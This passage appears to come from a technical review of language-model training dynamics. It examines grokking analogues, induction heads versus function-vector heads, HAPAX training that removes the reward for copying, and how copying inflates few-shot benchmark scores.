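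Muckatira and colleagues also object that there is no held-out set, and that the benchmark results come from checkpoints Li and colleagues had fine-tuned, which makes it unclear how much of the pattern is due to pre-training. For maths, for example, Li and colleagues trained each checkpoint for three passes over a set of problems with solutions, adjusting only a small number of added weights. The benchmark score therefore depends partly on how much a checkpoint gains from this extra training. Li and colleagues ran a check without fine-tuning on a model with 55 million parameters, but they report only how its routing relates to accuracy, not the delays between paired groups.

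### Routing as a measure of hidden progress

For each text, Li and colleagues listed the experts to which the router gave the most weight in each layer, up to 70% of the total. They measured the distance between two texts as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. After a group of texts counted as memorised, the distances within the group kept falling although the loss was flat. The router's choices for a single text in successive layers also became more alike.

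Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely. The correlation was between −0.93 and −0.98 for the distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for the similarity of successive layers. For the training loss in maths it was only −0.04. (By the printed formula, a higher value of the second measure means less similar layers, so the sign was presumably reversed.)

These correlations rest on very few checkpoints, because Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. The exact values suggest about four to six per domain. In such a short series, anything that changes steadily will correlate strongly with accuracy, including the step number, which would have been a good baseline.

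The results rule out the simple explanation that the router became more uniform for all inputs. In that case, maths texts and code texts would also have grown closer to each other, but the distance between them went up and down with no clear trend. So the model apparently goes on developing shared processing for related texts after its loss on them has levelled off. This kind of hidden progress also occurs in grokking, but the results don't show that it replaces memorised answers. The paper's theorem linking routing to generalisation doesn't show this either, because it assumes a router that stays fixed during training.

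### Sorting test sentences by exposure

Muckatira and colleagues come closer to a real split. They use BLiMP, a set of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

They extract a critical phrase from each pair, the shortest stretch of words that contains both the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either one occurred word for word in the training text, the pair counts as exposed and is treated as a training example. The other pairs are unexposed and serve as the held-out set.

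The experiments used models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, trained for 2,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tested every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model. The lag between exposed and unexposed pairs was measured at a threshold of 80% accuracy.

A lag could arise by chance, particularly when one group is small. To check this, Muckatira and colleagues divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes, and calculated the lag for each division. If $c$ of the random lags are at least as long as the real one, then

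$$p = \frac{c+1}{1{,}001}.$$

The smallest possible value is about 0.001, which occurs when no random division matches the real lag. A value of 0.024 means that about 23 random divisions matched it.

| What differs within a pair | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | $p$ in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun after a determiner ("this sketch" / "this sketches") | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.087 |
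| determiner before a noun | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.682, 0.911, 0.706 |
| verb after a subject ("Paula references" / "Paula reference") | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 |
| subject before a verb ("students perform" / "student perform") | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, none | 0.001, 0.001, none |
| irregular verb form ("went bad" / "gone bad") | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 |
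| predicate after "there" ("There is soon to" / "There is willing to") | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 0.024, 0.030, 0.002 |

Five of the six phenomena had a significant lag in at least two runs. In the run without a value, the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. The smaller and larger models generally had lags too. As accuracy improved during this period, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences mostly grew as well, so the result doesn't depend only on a right-or-wrong score.

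The results for verbs after a subject come closest to grokking. In one run, accuracy on the unexposed pairs was apparently only 51–57% over the first 300 steps, and the exposed pairs had probably reached 80% by then. For the construction with "there", the unexposed pairs passed 70% before the exposed ones reached 80%, so the gap in accuracy between the two groups was never large.

None of the cases is grokking in the strict sense. The training loss fell from 7.6 to 4.0 over the 2,000 steps, so the lag occurs while the model is learning fastest rather than after it has fitted its data. A score of 80 per cent on the exposed pairs is also well short of a perfect fit. Muckatira and colleagues accept much of this. They call the result an analogue of grokking and stress that the model may have met the rule behind an unexposed pair in many other sentences.

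### Exposure or frequency?

A random division mixes common and rare words in both groups. The real division doesn't, because phrases that occur in a few hundred million tokens of text tend to consist of common words in common combinations. Comparing the real division with random ones therefore shows that the exposed pairs are easier, but not that exposure made them easier.

The results for nouns after a determiner show a sign of this problem. Accuracy on what appear to be the unexposed pairs was only 21%, 17% and 28% at steps 100, 200 and 300. A model that had not learned agreement should score about 50%, unless something else favoured the wrong answer. The model tested was probably biased towards whichever noun form was more common. If "sketch" is much more frequent than "sketches", the phrase "these sketches" is likely to be missing from the training text, and the model is also likely to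 choose the wrong form.

The phenomenon with no lag fits this explanation. Its pairs differ in the determiner, as in "these sketches" and "this sketches", so the frequency of the shared noun largely cancels out. In the five phenomena with a lag, the pairs differ in a noun, a verb or a predicate such as "willing", and one option may be far more common than the other.

Muckatira and colleagues cite evidence that word frequency has only a small effect on grammatical tasks, but that evidence comes from fully trained models. Frequency could matter much more in the first 2,000 steps. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) gives an example from a model with 11.5 million parameters. The model learned to prefer "she" after "Sue cried because", and got 94% of held-out cases right by step 925. By about step 3,500 it was almost always wrong, because "he" is more common overall, although the training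 data still contained evidence for the rule. The model kept the rule when trained on children's stories, where such evidence is much more frequent.

Another difficulty is that a pair counts as exposed if its phrase occurs at any point in the 2,000 steps, so at step 300 the model may not have trained on the phrase yet. Testing each pair just before and just after its phrase first occurs could separate the two explanations. Accuracy should rise at that point if exposure matters. If only frequency matters, pairs with common phrases should already have higher accuracy before then.

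The choice of phenomena also limits the conclusions. Of BLiMP's 67 datasets, Muckatira and colleagues excluded 19 that the models learned almost at once and 27 on which they never reached 80%. They then excluded others that had too few exposed pairs, no suitable phrase, or unexposed pairs that stayed below 80%. These exclusions were reasonable, because a lag can be measured only if both groups cross the threshold, and they did not select for exposed pairs being ahead. But the "five of six" result covers only cases in which a lag could be measured, so it can't be taken as a result about grammar in general.

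Researchers could remove the frequency problem by choosing half of the phrases at random and deleting every training sentence that contains one of them. Li and Sreedhar made a related edit to their training text, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names at chosen rates and leaving the rest unchanged. The rule weakened steadily as the rate increased.

### A proposed test for copying

The same idea could be applied to copying, where it is easier to make the two groups alike. Nobody seems to have carried out the proposal below.

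The experiment would use 20,000 random strings, each with a 12-token prefix and a 6-token ending, as in the test by Lv and colleagues. Half of the strings, chosen at random, would each appear twice in each of 50 passages spread over the training text. The model could predict the second occurrence in a passage either by copying the first or from memory. The added strings would total about 18 million tokens, or less than 0.05% of a 40-billion-token run. A second run without them would show whether they change when copying develops.

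In the test, each string would appear once in the input, followed later by its prefix alone. The distance between the two must be the same for trained and new strings, because copying from far back is harder. One would then measure the loss on the six-token ending at closely spaced checkpoints and calculate the lag between the two groups.

A lag alone would not show that the model had moved from memorising to copying. Training on a string makes its ending slightly more probable, so a model with a weak induction head could succeed on trained strings sooner than on new ones even if it were copying both. Two further tests are necessary. The first gives the model only the prefix, so that it can complete the string only from memory. The second puts the string in the input with a different ending.

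| Explanation | Trained strings before the jump | New strings before the jump | Trained string with a changed ending in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move from memorising to copying | right, even from the prefix alone | wrong | first the trained ending, later the changed one |
| Copying with a head start | right only if the string is in the input | wrong | first neither, later the changed one |
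| An incomplete copying circuit | wrong | wrong | first neither, later the changed one |

Only the first row would support grokking, and only if the model kept getting new strings wrong for much longer than it took to memorise the trained ones. Even then, the experiment would show only that a language model can grok copying when its data contain enough repeated strings, not that it does so in an ordinary training run.

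For ordinary runs, one could use the public Pythia checkpoints and their training data. Odd strings that recur on many web pages, such as licence numbers and file paths, could serve as the exposed group. Swapping their endings would create the unexposed group, with the same prefixes and endings in new combinations. A model that relies on memory should give the original endings even when the input contains the swapped ones, and it should stop doing so around the time it learns to copy random strings.

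## Which abilities of language models rest on copying

Lv and colleagues tested whether language models can repeat random strings, an ability few people need, because they regard copying as the basis of in-context learning in general. This view goes back to 2022, when Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers.

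The term "in-context learning" has two meanings, and much of the later disagreement comes from confusing them. The first is the fall in loss from early to late positions in a text, which the in-context learning score measures. The second is few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples and then an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues mostly used the first meaning because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular ability.

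### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at successive points in training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and the in-context learning score improved during the same early window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models they discuss first. More than 75% of the final gain from context developed in this window. The training loss curve also had a small bump there, where the loss briefly fell visibly faster than just before or after. Few new skills visibly affect the average loss, so the researchers took the bump as a sign of a widespread change.

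Their strongest evidence that small models rely on induction heads came from disabling individual attention heads, more than 50,000 times in all. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model relies on it at that point. It doesn't show that the ability developed because the head formed.

The experiment with smeared keys comes closer, because it changed the point in training at which the gain from context developed. However, smeared keys give the model easier access to the preceding token, which could help with more than copying.

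Some heads in their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One of them received lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had spread its attention evenly over the four types.

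Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by the size and type of model:

| Claim | Small models without feed-forward layers | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

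The researchers did not disable any heads in the large models, and had only about 15 saved versions of each. They also suggested that the timing could have a common cause. The model may learn in this window to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

### Heads that carry a task

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a model's internal state can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

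To find the heads that carry such vectors, they gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the output $a$ of one head with its average $\bar{a}$ over correct prompts. If $f(y)$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$, the head's score is

$$S_{FV} = f(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - f(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

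The study covers 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score. Disabling the strongest induction heads can therefore also disable heads that partly carry function vectors.

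Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by leaving the top function-vector heads intact when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the in-context learning score instead depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the difference shrank with size.

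This result seems to conflict with *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which reports that disabling induction heads harmed few-shot learning in large, widely used models. Blocking only their induction attention pattern did as much harm or more. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such effects to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. Their explanation may also fit the result with blocked attention. In a prompt with examples, an induction head would often attend to the example answers, and a function-vector head may need to attend to them too to work out the task.

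### Training without a reward for copying

A more direct test is to train a model that has no reason to copy and see which abilities it lacks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a training method called HAPAX, after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but a token does not count towards the loss if it and the token before it have already occurred together in the same context. In "q 7 b x q 7 b", the second q counts, but the 7 and b after it do not. If $U$ is the set of positions that count, the loss is

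$$L_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

An ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, started from the same initial weights and trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, the training loss left out 31.7% of those tokens.

Two earlier attempts by Şahin and colleagues to prevent copying had failed. When they penalised the induction attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they reset the weights of induction heads as these formed, a smaller model ended up with three times as many. Copying helps so much in predicting ordinary text that when one way of copying is blocked, the model learns another.

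Removing the reward worked much better. In the copying test, the model reads 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and must predict the last one. The HAPAX model's accuracy at the end of training was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only 1 of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. At step 5,000, a model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

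HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against it. Its rule excludes from the loss every position where the correct next token has already followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so copying is always wrong at the positions that remain. This probably explains why six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the matching token less likely, and why the model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

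### What the model lost and what it kept

Şahin and colleagues distinguish extractive tasks, whose answer is in the input, from abstractive ones, where the model has to produce something new. The table shows a selection of these tasks, with five examples in each prompt. For the abstractive tasks, none of the examples had the same answer as the test question.

| Task | Type | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
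|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | extractive | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Pick out a person's name | extractive | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Answer a question from a passage | extractive | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| Name a country's capital | abstractive | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb into the past tense | abstractive | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Translate a Spanish word | abstractive | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Capitalise a whole word | abstractive | 78.2% | 59.0% |

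Among the extractive tasks on which the two models differed significantly, the HAPAX model did worse on all but one. When the examples never contained the right answer, the models differed significantly on 28 of the 34 abstractive tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of those. In a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model did better on all 29 tasks with a significant difference.

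These counts overstate the HAPAX model's advantage. If the right answer never appears among the examples, every answer in the prompt is wrong, which favours a model that avoids repetition. The HAPAX model's average accuracy rose from 19.5% to 22.1% when the researchers withheld the right answer from the examples.

Translation and the word tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, give a fairer comparison because their answers rarely repeat. The ordinary model's average was the same in both settings, at 4.3% for translation and 30.3% for the word tasks. The HAPAX model scored about 6.1% and 39.9%. It may have done better because all of its training was on predicting tokens that were not repeats of this kind. These abilities are modest, but they clearly do not require good copying.

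HAPAX training made the model much worse at ordinary language modelling. At step 5,000, its loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, so it typically gave the right token only about a third as much probability.

Some reward for copying also remained, because the model treats "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens. A stricter variant therefore leaves out a position even if its pair of tokens only resembles an earlier pair, as measured by the cosine similarity of the tokens' vector representations with a threshold of 0.3. This excluded 52.5% of the training tokens and reduced accuracy on random strings by 89% relative to the ordinary model.

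The stricter variant kept some abstractive abilities and translated better than the ordinary model, averaging 7.9%. But it averaged only 10.9% over all 34 abstractive tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. With the right answers withheld, it was better on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference, but still had a lower average, at 12.8% against 15.1%. It scored close to zero on sentiment and commonsense questions. Şahin and colleagues did not train a model that left out the same large share of tokens at random, so the losses could come from the smaller amount of useful training rather than the lack of copying.

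### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

A model may need induction heads earlier in training even if it can later do few-shot tasks without them. Yin and Steinhardt followed attention heads through eight saved versions of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

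They conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which gradually replace them because they work better. The mechanism in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) makes such a change easier to imagine. In prompts where each sum is one too high, the study found heads arranged much like an induction circuit, except that they carry the function "add one" instead of a token. But this similarity does not show that one kind of head develops from the other.

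The conjecture does not explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. A falling induction score also does not necessarily mean that a head has stopped contributing to copying. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes heads in OLMoE that lost the induction pattern but were still necessary for copying, because they had switched to detecting duplicates within the same circuit. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that some heads may serve as both induction and function-vector heads, with induction scores that fall as their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely, because disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms performance.

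HAPAX provides the best evidence that few-shot learning does not need a strong induction stage. Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model and were important for its few-shot accuracy. When the right answers were withheld from the examples, it began to succeed at abstractive tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. In two further pairs of runs, both models stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. If strong induction heads had to form before few-shot learning could begin, the HAPAX models should have improved later than the ordinary ones.

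But the HAPAX model could still copy about a third as well as the ordinary one, and perhaps weak induction is enough. Training also ended at step 19,900. At that step in the Pythia models, function-vector heads had only recently appeared and were still getting stronger.

A link in ordinary training is still plausible, even if models don't need it. When Şahin and colleagues disabled only the two strongest previous-token heads, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually. The ordinary model may have come to depend on parts of the induction circuit because they were already there. The two models started from identical weights, so one could check whether the heads that became function-vector heads in the HAPAX model went through an induction stage in the ordinary one.

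### What the in-context learning score measures

Şahin and colleagues reverse the sign of the in-context learning score, so a higher value means a larger gain from context. In the two further runs, the ordinary models' score rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. The HAPAX models' score was near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. However, the HAPAX models did abstractive tasks at least as well as the ordinary models, so a score at or below zero does not show that a model has learned nothing from context.

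The score probably became negative because repeats are more common late in a text, and these models had learned not to predict them. To remove this effect, the researchers recalculated the score for the main pair of models on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying. The ordinary model's score then showed no sudden change either, and it did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

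The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore mainly evidence that a model has learned to copy. We can learn little from it about when the model becomes able to infer a task from examples. Copying also helps explain the bump in the training loss. If nearly a third of all tokens complete a pair that has already occurred in the context, a model that learns to use these repeats can quickly lower its average loss by a considerable amount.

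### Would earlier copying improve in-context performance?

Lv and colleagues hoped that techniques from research on grokking would help models copy sooner and so improve their in-context performance, both in few-shot learning and in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents placed in its prompt. They did not test few-shot learning because they could not afford to train models that were good enough at it.

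Lv and colleagues' hope is reasonable for extractive tasks. The HAPAX model, which hardly copies, was bad at picking out names and at answering questions from a passage, so these tasks need some ability to copy. But comparing it with a model that copies well doesn't show that learning to copy 5 billion tokens earlier in training, as Lv and colleagues achieved with dropout, would make a model any better by the end of training.

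There is less reason for hope for abstractive tasks, since suppressing copying neither prevented nor delayed the learning of these tasks. Model size might matter here. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads affected few-shot accuracy about as much as function-vector heads did. Lv and colleagues' models had 162 million parameters, which is much closer to this size than to that of the large models in which induction heads hardly mattered.

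They could test their hope with two models they have already trained. At 10 billion tokens, copying accuracy had jumped in the model with dropout but not in the one without it. If copying helps, the model with dropout should do better on extractive tasks at that point. A difference on abstractive tasks, with the right answers withheld from the examples, would be evidence for the broader claim, provided that models this small can do such tasks at all.

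### Reading training curves and benchmark scores

In the HAPAX experiments, the bump in the loss does not mark when most in-context learning abilities emerged. The ordinary models' gain from copying had peaked by step 1,600, but their accuracy on abstractive tasks was still below 3% at step 3,000.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) breaks down the loss by individual example and by direction of change in the weights, then groups examples whose loss falls at the same time. This reveals sudden improvements in particular skills that the overall loss hides.

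A model can also change long before its accuracy does. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested models on prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and following the rule gives another. During training, the models began to give more weight to the relevant parts of the prompt than to the conflicting examples long before their accuracy rose above chance. About a third of the 17 models in the study preferred the copied answer.

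A benchmark does not measure this distinction if copying can produce the right answer. Suppose a task has four equally common labels and the prompt contains five examples. The right label appears in at least one example 76% of the time ($1 - 0.75^5$). A model that repeats the label of a randomly chosen example is right 25% of the time without using the question.

One task in the HAPAX evaluation, matching musicians to their instruments, has only four labels. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on this task, but 0.0% when Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never had the right label.

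Across all 34 abstractive tasks, the ordinary model's average score at the end of training fell from 20.6% to 15.1% when the right answer was withheld from the prompt, so more than a quarter of its apparent ability depended on having the answer there. Three tasks that classify whole passages account for over half of this drop. Averaged over training, the gap between the two evaluations was 4.7 percentage points for the ordinary model and 0.8 for the HAPAX model. The ordinary model leads the HAPAX model by 1.1 points in the standard evaluation but trails it by 7 points when the answers are withheld.

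Both evaluations are biased. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", withholding the right one gives all five examples the same wrong label, so a model could reasonably treat the label as constant. The ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, which reflects the examples' influence rather than the model's ability to judge sentiment. A fairer test would use tasks where nearly every question has a different answer, so that neither copying nor avoiding the labels in the prompt would help much.
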